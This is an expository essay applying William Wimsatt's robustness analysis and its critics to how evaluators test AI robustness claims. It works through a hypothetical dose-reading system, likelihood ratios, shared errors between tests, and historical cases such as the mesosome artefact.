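# Wimsatt's robustness analysis applied to tests of AI robustness

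## What a robustness claim about an AI system says

Robustness analysis is a method for deciding which findings to trust by checking whether a result stays the same across several independent means of detecting it, and trying to explain the cases where it does not. The philosopher of science William Wimsatt (1981) set out the method in four steps in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, and traced the idea to Aristotle. Engineers who build artificial intelligence (AI) usually use "robust" differently, to describe a system whose behaviour holds up as conditions change. Hospitals, regulators and developers would like to know which systems are robust in this sense, but mostly they have only a few test results to go on. The question is whether Wimsatt's method applies to those results, so that agreement among several dissimilar tests can support the claim that a system is robust when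 one test could not.

### Two uses of one word

A finding is robust when several independent means of detection agree on it. This robustness comes in degrees and depends on what researchers have so far been able to try. *Robustness and Reality*, by Eronen, contrasts temperature, which physicists can measure or derive in a great many independent ways, with the Higgs boson, for which they have very few. Eronen also stresses that the criterion is fallible, since a finding may be robust by the standards of its day and still be wrong. A system's robustness is different because, once someone has fixed the conditions and the permitted loss of performance, the system either stays within the limit or does not, whether or not anyone has tested it.

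A finding about an AI system can be robust even when the system is fragile. For example, five dissimilar tests might all show that a system breaks down when the page layout changes. A system might also be robust without anyone having good evidence that it is.

In a later chapter for *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (2012), edited by Soler, Trizio and colleagues, Wimsatt explicitly distinguished "inferential" robustness, which belongs to conclusions, from "material" robustness, which belongs to things, such as organisms that keep their characteristic features under genetic disturbance. Calcott (2011), in *Wimsatt and the robustness family*, distinguishes three conceptions of robustness, since deriving a theorem from several different models is arguably different from detecting an object with several instruments. AI evaluators also use the inferential sense. *Eval Factsheets* (2025),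 a framework for documenting AI evaluations, has an entry for "evaluation robustness", which concerns whether results remain stable under reasonable variations, such as a change of model judge (a language model that scores another system's outputs).

In *Beyond generalization*, their philosophical theory of robustness in machine learning, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) point out an obstacle to applying Wimsatt's method to AI systems. Theoretical biologists and economists who do robustness analysis look for what several models have in common, whereas machine-learning researchers run one model on varied data. Varying the data does not by itself vary the means of detection. If an evaluator runs the same benchmark at five levels of noise, the results cover more conditions but all come from one instrument, so a flaw in that instrument affects all five. To apply Wimsatt's method to an AI system,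 an evaluator has to treat the tests themselves as the means of detection and ask how they differ.

### The parts of a claim

A robustness claim about an AI system says that its performance stays within a stated limit when certain conditions vary. For example, the developer of a system that reads medication doses from clinical notes might claim that it makes at most 2 errors per 100 doses, whatever the hospital, writer or layout.

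Freiesleben and Grote give a general answer. In ordinary speech one calls a person or a coffee machine robust and leaves it there, as if robustness were a property of one thing. On their account it is a relation with several places. There is a target, which has to stay stable (most often the performance of the deployed model), and a modifier, which changes (most often the data that the model meets in use). The domain is the set of changes to the modifier that one takes into account, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. Written out, a target *T* is robust to a modifier *M* over the domain *D* with tolerance *α* if

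*d*(*T*, *T* | do(*M*) = *m*) ≤ *α* for every *m* in *D*.

The expression "do(*M*) = *m*" means that someone sets the modifier to the value *m*, and *d* measures the distance between the target as it ordinarily is and the target after that change.

The word "every" makes this definition demanding, because a single bad condition in the domain makes the claim false, however rare that condition is. Suppose the dose reader makes 1 error per 100 doses at ninety-nine hospitals and 9 per 100 at the hundredth. With equal numbers of notes from each hospital, the average is 1.08 errors per 100 doses, well under the limit, but the claim is false because the hundredth hospital exceeds the limit.

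The definition is also more permissive than a hospital would like, because it limits only the change from the ordinary level. A system that made 10 errors per 100 doses under all conditions would be perfectly stable. Freiesleben and Grote accept this, but see little point in asking about robustness unless a system performs well under ordinary conditions. In practice, it is simpler to include a maximum error rate in the claim. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) do so in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* with what they call an acceptance criterion, such as a minimum accuracy that an image classifier must keep when the test images contain random noise of a stated severity.

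A robustness claim states that a given AI system keeps a given behaviour, within a stated tolerance, over a stated range of conditions. In the example, the behaviour is reading doses correctly, the tolerance is 2 errors per 100, and the range covers hospitals, writers and layouts. The system also needs careful definition. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish the trained model from the wider system around it, which here might include the software that extracts text from a scanned page. They also note that test results can go out of date when the developer changes the model or the conditions of use change. Wimsatt, thinking of organisms and machines, endorses a very similar scheme from the philosopher Thomas Nickles, in which a system is robust to a given disturbance, to a given degree, with stated exceptions.

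How strict the tolerance should be depends on the use. Freiesleben and Grote would allow a much smaller tolerance for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that filters out emails from fraudulent academic publishers. The choice of what to count matters too. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) compare a video filter for children, where letting one harmful clip through is worse than blocking several harmless ones, with a shoplifting detector, where the operator may accept false alarms. A plain count of errors ignores such differences. Under the dose reader's claim, a missed dose and a tenfold overdose count equally, though a real hospital probably would not treat them that way.

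### Why the range has to be stated

People easily leave the range of circumstances out of a robustness claim. Tamponi and colleagues describe the technical report ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 as the only international standard on robustness that the EU had adopted by 2025. The report calls a system robust if it can maintain its usual performance "under any circumstances". *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, still uses that definition.

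We can't learn anything by testing a system against the definition, whether we read it literally or loosely. No useful system fits the literal reading, because there are always some data on which a given model does worse. Freiesleben and Grote cite the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results in learning theory, for this point. If we read the definition loosely, using common sense to decide which circumstances count, it fits any system, because the developer can answer each failure by saying that nobody meant to include that circumstance.

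In *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, Hornischer (2026) proves a limit on requiring a system that gives a certain output to give the same output on every sufficiently similar input. If a chain of small steps links all inputs, the system must give that output on every input or on none. Suppose any string of characters counts as a note, and two notes are similar if they differ by one character. One keystroke turns a prescription for 5 mg into a prescription for 50 mg, and enough keystrokes turn any note into any other. If the reading "5 mg" had to stay the same after each keystroke, the system would read 5 mg in every note or in none. One remedy is to allow only changes that leave the prescribed dose the same. Hornischer sees more promise in a probabilistic notion of robustness, and a claim that allows 2 errors in 100 is at least a step in that direction.

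Two AI systems can both be correctly called "robust" without having been tested under any of the same conditions. *Lost in Vagueness* reports that computer-vision researchers have used the word for plain accuracy on unseen test images, for accuracy on corrupted images and for resistance to deliberate attack. For AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling other software, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes failures of the surrounding infrastructure, harmless changes in the environment (such as a database returning its columns in another order) and rewordings of the user's request. An agent may handle all the rewordings but fail at the first timeout. As Owotogbe and colleagues put it, evidence under one type of change does not establish robustness under every other type.

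Vagueness about robustness has legal consequences. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of robustness, but Tamponi and colleagues complain that it gives no metrics or thresholds a provider could use to show compliance. A provider that breaches the requirement can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

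The dose reader's claim needs tightening on the same grounds. "Whatever the hospital" could include a veterinary hospital, or one whose staff write in Portuguese, so here it means the hospitals of one country, with notes in English and in any layout those hospitals use. "Whatever the writer" is harder to define because it could include a writer who wants the system to fail. Whether to include such writers depends on who might gain from a misread dose, and the claim here includes them.

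### Three tests and the false pass

Evaluators have three tests for the dose reader, and it passes a test if it makes at most 2 errors per 100 doses.

- Test A is a public benchmark with typing errors added. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with agreed answers, on which anyone can score a system.
- Test B consists of notes from hospitals absent from the training data.
- Test C consists of notes that clinicians write to mislead the system, for example by placing a discontinued dose next to the current one.

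Test B tests for distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is used on. In Hornischer's example, which is close to the invented case, developers train a model on patient data from a few hospitals, and then many hospitals use it. Freiesleben and Grote describe a real failure caused by such a shift. A system for detecting diabetic eye disease did as well as certified ophthalmologists during training, but in a field study in Thailand it could not grade many of the images because the clinics were poorly lit.

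The notes in test C are adversarial inputs, which someone designed to cause an error. The standard example, which Hornischer repeats, is a small sticker on a stop sign that makes an image classifier label the sign as a speed limit.

Any of these tests can be misleading. A false pass occurs when a system passes a test but is not robust. How strongly a pass supports a claim of robustness depends mostly on how often false passes occur.

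### What one pass is worth

Suppose the dose reader passes test A. How strongly this supports the claim depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. Even if a pass is likely when the claim is true, it is weak evidence if it is nearly as likely when the claim is false. If the probability of a pass is 0.9 when the claim is true and 0.3 when it is false, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3.

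Suppose that 500 of 1,000 systems satisfy the claim. Of those, 450 pass the test, and so do 150 of the other 500. Of the 600 systems that pass, 450 satisfy the claim, so a pass raises the probability that a system satisfies it from 0.5 to 0.75. The calculation is quicker in odds. Systems that satisfy the claim are three times as likely to pass, so a pass turns even odds into 3 to 1. Someone who began with a probability of 0.1 would end at 0.25 and should still think the claim is probably false.

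A failure would be stronger evidence than a pass here. Its probability is 0.1 if the claim is true and 0.7 if it is false, so it would lower the claim's probability from 0.5 to 0.125. Reducing false passes would also help more than reducing false failures. If every good system passed, the likelihood ratio for a pass would rise only from 3 to about 3.3. If the probability of a false pass fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the ratio would be 9, and a pass would raise the claim's probability from 0.5 to 0.9.

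The figure of 0.3 is therefore the one to worry about, and it is hard to obtain. Testing the dose reader again will not provide it, because nobody knows yet whether the dose reader is good or bad. *Eval Factsheets* recommends pilot studies on systems already known to be good or bad, to check that an evaluation can tell them apart. This helps only to the extent that the known bad systems fail in the ways the new one might. Many different defects would make the claim false, and 0.3 is some average over them. For example, a system that goes wrong only on unfamiliar layouts would easily pass test A, but one that goes wrong on misspelled drug names would not.

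The system could also have passed test A by luck. If errors are independent, a system with a true rate of 4 per 100, twice the limit, will make 2 errors or fewer in about 23 per cent of samples of 100 doses. With samples of 1,000 doses, it would stay within the limit less than once in a thousand tries. NIST, the US standards institute, has recommended statistical models that estimate the uncertainty in benchmark scores more precisely, and has tried them on 22 language models and three benchmarks.

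Test A is public, so the system's training data may have included its notes or close copies of them, which is known as contamination. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes a coding benchmark with highly stable scores whose best performers were the models that had trained on the website the questions came from. Rerunning such a benchmark gives the same scores and the same wrong conclusion. Adding typing errors to the notes might not help much, since a misspelled note can still be recognisable.

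Or the system may get the right answers without relying on the doses in the notes. A system that returned the customary dose of each drug would do well wherever most patients receive customary doses. Something similar happens with AI agents that analyse biological data. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports experiments in which agents often kept their original answer after the researchers had changed the evidence. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude models averaged 95 per cent accuracy, but only 41 per cent on a measure of whether the answers rested on the evidence. When the researchers hid the names of the genes, the agents responded more to reversed evidence, which suggests that prior knowledge had been overriding the data. The system may also rely on a shortcut, an incidental feature that accompanies the right answer in the available data. Freiesleben and Grote mention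 a pneumonia model that relied on hooks at the edges of X-ray images. The dose reader's shortcut might be a template that always puts the dose after the same heading.

The scoring could be wrong, for instance if the marking program ignores units and treats 5 micrograms as 5 milligrams. A genuine pass could also be weak evidence for the claim, because the system might handle typing errors but fail on something else in the range. A larger version of test A would help rule out luck, but not the other explanations.

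## Wimsatt's robustness analysis

An evaluator needs a different kind of test to rule out contamination, shortcuts or faulty scoring as the reason a system passed. Wimsatt observed in 1981 that scientists in many fields cross-check their results this way but seldom discuss the practice. His paper appeared in a volume honouring the psychologist Donald Campbell, and Springer reprinted it in 2012 as a chapter of *Characterizing the Robustness of Science*.

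### The four steps

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a variety of independent ways of deriving, identifying or measuring something.
2. Look for what stays the same across their results.
3. Work out how far the agreement extends and what conditions it depends on.
4. Explain any relevant cases in which it breaks down.

Suppose the dose reader passes tests A, B and C, which are the different ways of measuring. The evaluator then varies the conditions and finds that the result holds for typed notes but not for scanned ones. The dose reader fails on scanned notes because the text-extraction software drops decimal points, so 2.5 mg becomes 25 mg. The evaluator now has a narrower claim, about typed notes only, and a fault for the developer to repair.

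The method is meant to distinguish what is real from artefacts of the instrument or the observer's point of view. In Wimsatt's simplest example, people see and feel the edge of a table in roughly the same place. Few illusions could affect sight and touch so consistently, and this is the main reason for trusting that the edge is really there. Dreams and drug-induced hallucinations can involve several senses at once, but they do not stay consistent over time or between observers, so further checks expose them.

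Another of his examples shows how combining results can hide something real. Scientists combined many images of Mars to bring out faint detail, so that random noise averaged out while the planet's fixed features grew stronger. The moon Deimos was never in the same place twice, so the program removed it as noise. The scientists knew that Deimos existed and could adjust the program to recover it. Similarly, an average over many hospitals can hide a failure at one of them, but an evaluator might not know to look for it.

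Wimsatt applies the procedure to experiments, mathematical models and psychological tests as well as to the senses. He treats these different activities as one method because they all serve to separate the real from the illusory and all need means of detection that are at least partly independent.

### Campbell, Feynman and Levins

Wimsatt credits Campbell with doing the most to develop the idea of robustness. Campbell opposed definitional operationalism, the view that a scientific term means whatever operation scientists use to measure it. On this view, two different measurement methods measure two different quantities, and it makes no sense to ask whether an instrument is wrong.

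Campbell replied that every instrument responds to things other than its target. A galvanometer, which measures electric current by the movement of a needle, also responds to friction and stray magnetic fields. Its makers can reduce these influences but not eliminate them. Campbell therefore recommended measuring each quantity in two or more ways whose irrelevant influences differ as much as possible, and called this multiple operationalism. With Donald Fiske, he developed the idea into a procedure for checking psychological tests. The same argument applies to benchmarks. Someone who defined robustness as a high score on test A could never discover that the scores were high because of contamination.

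Wimsatt borrowed a contrast between two ways of organising a theory from the physicist Richard Feynman. A "Greek" theorist derives everything from a few axioms, while a "Babylonian" knows many connected results, can start from any of them, and can replace a forgotten or mistaken one by reasoning from the others. Feynman compared the Babylonian's theory to a bridge with more members than it needs. Wimsatt adds that this structure could explain why contradictions do so little damage in real science. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, but in a well-connected theory the damage stops at results with independent support.

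Wimsatt took the word "robust" from the biologist Richard Levins, who worked with mathematical models of animal and plant populations. These models contain simplifications known to be false, so a surprising result might come from the simplifications and not from the biology. Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all lead to similar results, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He thought of this as sampling from a space of possible models, and Wimsatt points out that nobody can be sure the sample is representative.

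Wimsatt treats Campbell's use of several instruments and Levins's use of several models as one method, although the instruments all respond to the object they measure and the models do not. Later critics objected to this grouping.

### Chains and alternatives

Wimsatt supports the method with an argument from reliability theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict failures. Suppose a conclusion depends on a chain of *m* steps, each of which goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. The whole chain is sound with probability

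(1 − *p*)^*m*.

With *p* = 0.2 and *m* = 3, this is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so an argument with three fairly reliable steps is sound only about half the time. Even very reliable steps make an unreliable argument if there are enough of them. With a 1 per cent chance of error at each step, a chain of 100 steps is sound only about 37 per cent of the time. An argument is therefore usually less reliable than its weakest step, because it can also fail at any of the others.

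Now suppose that there are *m* independent ways of reaching the conclusion and that any one of them is enough. The conclusion loses its support only if all of them fail, which happens with probability

*p*^*m*.

With the same numbers, the probability that all three alternatives fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, and each further alternative divides it by five. The alternatives can differ in reliability. If they fail with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the probability that all of them fail is 0.006, so the conclusion is safer than if it rested on the best one alone.

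Wimsatt used these formulas to defend Feynman's Babylonian. A theorist who removes redundant assumptions from a theory is left with fewer and longer derivations. Both changes make the conclusions less reliable, unless the theorist never makes mistakes.

A single AI test is itself a chain. For a pass on test B to be good evidence, the notes must be typical of the hospitals in the claim, the reference doses must be correct and the marking program must compare doses properly. If each of these independently has a 0.2 chance of being wrong, the probability that all three are right is 0.512. Checking each step more carefully would help, and so would adding a test with different notes, reference doses and marking program.

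### What the second formula means for tests

For AI tests, *p* is the probability that a system passes a given test if it is not robust. With three independent tests and *p* = 0.2, the probability that a non-robust system passes all three is 0.008, or about 8 in every 1,000 such systems. This is easy to mistake for the probability that a system that has passed all three tests is not robust.

The difference can be large. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 systems are robust, and that a robust system passes each test with probability 0.9, again independently. About 73 of the robust systems pass all three tests, since 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. About 7 of the 900 non-robust systems also pass all three. Roughly 9 per cent of the systems that pass are therefore not robust, which is more than ten times the 0.8 per cent of non-robust systems that pass. If only 10 of the 1,000 systems were robust, about 7 robust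 and 8 non-robust systems would pass all three tests, and any one of them would more likely be non-robust than robust.

By the same calculation, about 27 per cent of the robust systems fail at least one of the three tests, so requiring a pass on every test would wrongly reject them. Using several tests protects against false passes in the way that alternative lines of support protect a conclusion. However, false failures accumulate with each added test, like errors in a chain of reasoning.

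This reasoning also depends on the tests giving false passes independently of one another. If the three tests gave false passes to exactly the same systems, a non-robust system would pass all three with probability 0.2, which is twenty-five times 0.008.

### Why Wimsatt calls the method a heuristic

Wimsatt presents robustness analysis as a heuristic rather than a proof procedure. He uses the term for a method that does not guarantee a correct answer, takes much less time and effort than a method that would, if there is one, and makes systematic errors, failing repeatedly in the same kinds of case. He calls this pattern of errors the bias of the heuristic.

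Wimsatt conjectures that anyone who understands how a heuristic works can construct problems on which it always fails. This matters for AI evaluation because developers often know which tests their systems will face. A developer who knows that evaluators will test a system on typing errors, new hospitals and misleading notes can train it on all three. Agreement among the tests is then weaker evidence about how the system performs under other conditions in the range.

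The best-known bias of robustness analysis is pseudorobustness, in which the means of detection agree because they share an error. Wimsatt's example is a group of models in evolutionary biology that reached the same conclusion from different assumptions but also shared several false ones. Good researchers can miss such errors for a long time, partly because one heuristic can hide the biases of another. But systematic errors leave a pattern, and researchers who notice it can sometimes trace it to the habit that produced it and correct for that habit.

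### Whether agreement among models is evidence

The sharpest criticism of the method, aimed at Levins's part of it, comes from Orzack and Sober (1993). In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, they objected that agreement among models is not empirical evidence, because working out what a model implies takes only mathematics, not observation. As Weisberg (2005) summarises their argument in *Robustness Analysis*, if modellers know that at least one of their models is true, anything that all the models imply must also be true. If they know that every model is false, or don't know whether any is true, the agreement gives them no reason to believe the result. Levins's models all contained false simplifications, so on this argument his method would not help in the cases for which he proposed it.

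Weisberg answers with an example about predators and prey. In the simplest model, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra studied independently, *r* is the rate at which the prey multiply and *k* the rate at which predators die. Two further constants, *a* and *b*, describe how quickly predators catch prey and how efficiently they turn the catch into offspring. Over time, the two populations average

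predators = *r* / *a*, prey = *k* / (*ab*).

A pesticide that kills both species lowers *r* and raises *k*, so the average number of predators falls and the average number of prey rises. If it changes *r* and *k* by 20 per cent each, both averages also change by 20 per cent.

The pesticide's effect could easily be an artefact of a very simple model, as some of the model's other results are. For instance, its populations oscillate forever, but this endless oscillation disappears once the modeller limits how many prey the habitat can support. The pesticide's effect remains after that change, and after a further change that limits how fast a predator can eat.

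Weisberg concludes that such work identifies a conditional statement: other things being equal, if the growth of the prey mostly controls the number of predators, and the death of predators mostly controls the number of prey, a general pesticide will increase the prey and reduce the predators. Whether a particular lake or field meets the condition is best determined by observation. Confidence in the conditional comes from what Weisberg calls low-level confirmation, the earlier evidence that equations of this kind can represent real populations. Researchers find the conditional through agreement among the models, but that agreement does not confirm it. Weisberg thus defends Levins's method as useful while conceding Orzack and Sober's main point.

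Dethier (2022) grants them much less in *The Unity of Robustness*. Suppose someone drops an object, a radar gun shows it moving at about 10 metres per second after one second, and a model of free fall gives the same figure. Either result can reasonably raise one's confidence that falling objects reach that speed, if there is reason to trust its source. To combine two such reports, one multiplies their likelihood ratios, then corrects for any difference between how strongly the reports are correlated if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. The calculation is the same whether a report came from an instrument or a model. Someone who distrusts a model should expect favourable reports from it even if the hypothesis is false, so the likelihood ratio of those reports will be close to 1.

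On this account, a model with false assumptions can still be useful. Newtonian models of the solar system are strictly false but give accurate results for many purposes. Experiments can also share faulty assumptions, as when several rely on the same faulty thermometer. But Dethier accepts that agreement among models is usually weaker evidence in practice, and harder to weigh. When climate scientists replace one flawed representation of clouds with another and get the same result, hardly anyone can say how much support this adds. Harris thinks people are misled by the common intuition that it would be a remarkable coincidence if several models agreed on a conclusion that did not hold in the real world. Models that share a false simplification may agree because of it.

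In *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* (2026), Lehtinen accepts that agreement among models gives a result no direct empirical support, but argues that it can give indirect support. Climate models that share the assumption of rising carbon dioxide but treat clouds differently reproduce the warming measured so far and predict further warming. If both results hold when the treatment of clouds changes, both are more likely to depend on the carbon dioxide. The temperature record directly supports only the first result, but it then lends some support to the second. Runs without the added carbon dioxide typically fail to reproduce the observed warming of about 1 °C, which is further evidence of the dependence on carbon dioxide.

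Agreement may make a result only slightly more probable, and the result can still be improbable. Lehtinen thinks that many critics have attacked the stronger claim that agreement makes a result highly probable. Lehtinen (2024) argues in *Derivational Robustness and Independence* that modellers would need to show that a result does not depend on any of their false assumptions before they could be highly confident in it.

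In 2025 Orzack and Sober, joined by Brian McLoone, restated the objection in terms of logic. They argue that what a model implies is a logical truth, which a perfectly rational reasoner would already know, so deriving it could not change that reasoner's beliefs. Lehtinen replies that real modellers do not know what their models imply until they work it out. This seems right, but it limits the method, because once modellers have derived a result, deriving it again from the same assumptions adds nothing, whereas repeating an experiment can be worthwhile.

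All three replies to Orzack and Sober rely on something besides agreement among models. Weisberg's relies on the past success of the equations, Dethier's on some reason to think that each model's results correlate with the truth, and Lehtinen's on measurements that bear on the shared assumptions. Without such support, agreement among models would be as uninformative as the critics say.

### Simulators and machine-written inputs

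AI evaluators face a version of the same problem when they test a system in a simulator (software that imitates the system's real surroundings) or on inputs that a language model wrote. Suppose three language models each write 1,000 hospital notes with known doses, and the dose reader stays within its limit on all three sets.

This is partly an ordinary experiment, because the evaluators run the dose reader itself and count its errors. The objection about models therefore does not apply to the finding that it reads these notes correctly. But the notes are models of hospital notes. If none of the three language models writes the abbreviations that hurried doctors use, the dose reader could pass on all three sets and fail in a hospital, so agreement across the sets is not evidence that the notes are realistic.

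To find out, the evaluators could run a pilot study, as *Eval Factsheets* recommends, using older dose readers whose error rates in hospitals they already know. This would do for the notes what low-level confirmation does for Weisberg's equations, and it would supply the probabilities that Dethier's calculation requires. Suppose 9 of 10 older systems that did well in hospitals pass on the machine-written notes, but so do 8 of 10 that did badly. The likelihood ratio for a pass is then about 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, which would raise the claim's probability only from 0.5 to 0.53. If only 2 of the 10 bad systems passed, the ratio would be 4.5 and the probability would rise to 0.82. Estimates from twenty systems are rough, but better than a guess about how realistic the notes look.

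Lehtinen's argument suggests how real data might support results for conditions that evaluators can only simulate. Suppose the dose reader makes errors at the same rate on machine-written notes as on real notes from 20 hospitals. The evaluators then generate notes in a layout that no hospital has adopted yet, and the dose reader passes that test too. The matching error rates support the new result if the same features of the notes determine the errors in the real notes and in the new layout. They give it little support if the errors in the real notes came from misspelled drug names, while the danger in the new layout is that the dose appears in an unexpected place.

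The argument about repetition also carries over, with one qualification. Rerunning a simulator with the same settings and random numbers only repeats a calculation, at least if the AI system always responds to the same input in the same way. Generating 1,000 new notes with the same language model reduces the role of luck, but the new notes will have the same stylistic patterns as the old ones. Using a second language model helps to the extent that it changes something that might have caused the system to pass. Changing the patients' names would add almost nothing, since nobody expected the result to depend on them.

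Simulated tests are also easiest to multiply when evaluators know little about the real setting, which is when the tests are least useful. As Dethier notes, the more scientists know about something, the harder it is to build several different models that all fit what they know. But knowing more makes it easier to develop different instruments, because it shows scientists new ways to measure the thing. An evaluator with hardly any hospital data could generate ten different sets of plausible notes without knowing how much a pass on any of them means, and would probably learn more from a few hundred real notes.

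## Agreement that comes from a shared error

Wimsatt seems to have introduced the term "pseudorobustness" for agreement that comes from a shared error or assumption. He thought it explained a broad class of bad inferences in science, in which researchers presume without enough evidence that their methods are independent. He mentioned a criticism of IQ scales along these lines, but his main example was a set of evolutionary models of group selection.

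### Twelve models of group selection

Group selection is natural selection among groups, in which groups with a certain trait outlast other groups or produce more new ones. From the mid-1960s most leading theorists, including W. D. Hamilton, John Maynard Smith and E. O. Wilson, argued that it matters very little compared with selection among individuals. Mathematical models seemed to support them. In 1978 the biologist Michael Wade surveyed twelve models. All of them allowed group selection, but in almost all of them it had significant effects only under extreme conditions that should seldom occur in nature.

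Wade had also tried the experiment, using laboratory populations of flour beetles in which group selection worked either with or against individual selection. Group selection was strong enough to overwhelm opposing individual selection under a wide range of conditions. This contradicted the models, so Wade compared their assumptions. Most of the simplifications differed from model to model, but five kept recurring. Every model included at least three of the five, and five models included all of them. All five simplifications were unrealistic, and each one separately made group selection look weaker.

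For example, some models assumed that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they reproduce. Biologists since Darwin have known that differences in reproduction affect selection far more, so these models left out the larger factor. Another assumption in effect blended the groups together each generation. If every new group were an average of two old ones, the variation among groups would halve each generation, and after ten generations only about a thousandth of it would remain for selection to act on. Modellers also treated each trait as the product of a single gene, whereas the beetles' traits depended on several. This made it easier to assume that group and individual selection always oppose each other, which is untenable for traits that depend on many genes.

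Each of the twelve models made at least three of the same five false assumptions, so any two models had at least one in common, because three plus three is more than five. Even so, there may have been no single assumption that all twelve shared. Someone looking for one error behind all twelve results might have found none and decided that the models were independent.

Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so partisanship does not explain the pattern. Wimsatt blames habits of reductionist research, particularly thinking of a group as a collection of individuals and oversimplifying its surroundings. That diagnosis is plausible but harder to check than the list of assumptions. Wade's beetle experiments showed that group selection can be strong in a laboratory, which is enough to discredit the models but doesn't establish how often it is strong in the wild.

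### Mesosomes

Experiments can share errors too. In 1953 the microscopists Chapman and Hillier saw unfamiliar bodies near the growing cross-walls of bacteria. Philip Fitz-James named them mesosomes in 1960 and took them for organelles (working parts of the cell) made of folded membrane. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon 2017) reports that Fitz-James preserved the bacteria in several ways, examined them with both electron and light microscopes, and claimed to see mesosomes in living cells by using a special stain. Other researchers proposed functions for them, including energy production, spore formation and the separation of copied DNA.

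Accounts differ on how varied this evidence was. Stegenga and Menon write that biochemists purified mesosomes and ran many tests on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* (2012) says that nobody ever isolated them and that only electron microscopes could show them. In 1974 Higgins and Daneo-Moore noted in *Factors Influencing the Frequency of Mesosomes Observed in Fixed and Unfixed Cells* that purification was difficult because no known enzyme or chemical occurred only in mesosomes. This may explain part of the conflict, since biochemists could prepare a sample without being able to confirm that it contained mesosomes.

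Most of the evidence depended on first preserving, or "fixing", the cells with a chemical, usually osmium tetroxide, because an electron microscope works in a vacuum. Freeze-fracturing, a technique from the early 1960s, let biologists skip this step. They froze the cells, broke them open in a vacuum and made a metal replica of the broken surface. Yeast cells could even resume growing after the freezing.

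The new technique did not immediately cast doubt on mesosomes. Nanninga (1968), in *Structural Features of Mesosomes (Chondrioids) of Bacillus subtilis After Freeze-Etching*, still described them, and reported that treating some cells with osmium tetroxide before freezing showed how close the mesosomes lay to the cell's DNA. Nanninga (2023), in *Molecular Cytology of ‘Little Animals’*, recalls eventually concluding that freeze-fractured cells showed no mesosomes unless fixed first.

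Higgins and Daneo-Moore measured the difference in another species of bacterium by calculating the percentage of suitably cut cells in which they could see a mesosome.

| Treatment of the cells | Thin sections | Freeze fractures |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed with glutaraldehyde | 78 | 72 |
| Fixed with osmium tetroxide | 66–68 | 65 (cleanest fractures only) |
| Not fixed | – | about 5 |
| Not fixed, chilled, glycerol added | – | 50 |

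The two techniques gave closely matching results on fixed cells. With both, osmium tetroxide even gave slightly fewer mesosomes than glutaraldehyde. To a microscopist who had only these figures, the match would have looked like excellent confirmation, because the two techniques open a cell in very different ways.

Yet Higgins and Daneo-Moore, who also had the other figures, still believed in mesosomes. They thought that in unfixed cells the fracture usually cut straight across a mesosome, which made it hard to see, and that glycerol and fixatives made the fracture follow its surface instead. They also tested whether fixatives might create mesosomes because a dying cell went on making some molecules after it had stopped making others. The fixatives halted the production of DNA, RNA and protein alike, so this explanation failed. In earlier work they had found that mesosomes shrank when they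 blocked DNA synthesis and grew when they blocked protein synthesis, which seemed odd behaviour for an artefact.

The gap between 5 and 72 per cent could mean either that the fixative produced mesosomes or that it made existing ones visible. Later experiments supported the first explanation by showing that the fixatives directly damage bacterial membranes, and by the mid-1980s microbiologists had concluded that mesosomes were artefacts. Other kinds of damage seem to have a similar effect. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont of the Asian Citrus Psyllid* describes mesosome-like membranes in bacteria exposed to a toxic compound, and few in untreated bacteria.

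The correction took more than twenty years, partly for social reasons. Nanninga remembers disbelief and sometimes open hostility at conferences, and admits to softening the conclusion of a 1971 paper. There were also theoretical reasons to believe in mesosomes. *The Bacterial Nucleoid*, a memoir from the same Amsterdam laboratory, reports that the laboratory's director, Woutera van Iterson, had often seen mesosomes touching the DNA in thin sections. This fit a popular model in which the cell's membrane pulls the two copies of its DNA apart.

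### Avery's six lines of evidence

The shared step misled people in the mesosome case. It probably did not mislead Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty, but at the time they could not rule out that it had.

Biologists knew that harmless pneumonia bacteria could become virulent if they were injected into mice together with dead bacteria of a virulent type. Something in the dead cells transformed the living ones, apparently by changing their heredity. Most biologists expected this substance to be a protein, because proteins vary enormously and DNA seemed to be a monotonous structural material. In 1944 Avery's group purified the substance and offered six reasons for thinking that it was DNA:

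- Its proportions of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and phosphorus were close to those expected of DNA.
- Enzymes that break down protein and RNA did not affect its activity.
- An enzyme that breaks down DNA destroyed its activity.
- It absorbed ultraviolet light as DNA does.
- It moved in an electric field as DNA does.
- Its molecular weight was typical of DNA.

Critics replied that the sample might not be pure. The chemical tests of the day could miss a protein content of up to 5 per cent, and that protein might have caused the transformation. All six analyses began with the same purified substance, so an impurity could have caused the same error in all of them. For this reason Stegenga and Menon call the case a paradigm of pseudorobustness.

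The impurity would not have explained all six results equally well, though. Chemical composition, ultraviolet absorption, movement in an electric field and molecular weight all describe the bulk of a sample. If 95 per cent of it was DNA, these four results would have come out much the same whatever the other 5 per cent did, so they were almost no evidence against this objection, however many of them there were. The two enzyme experiments were much stronger evidence, because critics needed extra assumptions to explain them. They could suppose that nucleic acid shielded the protein from the enzymes that digest protein. But then they also had to explain why an enzyme that attacks DNA stopped the transformation, perhaps by supposing that the protein could not work without its covering.

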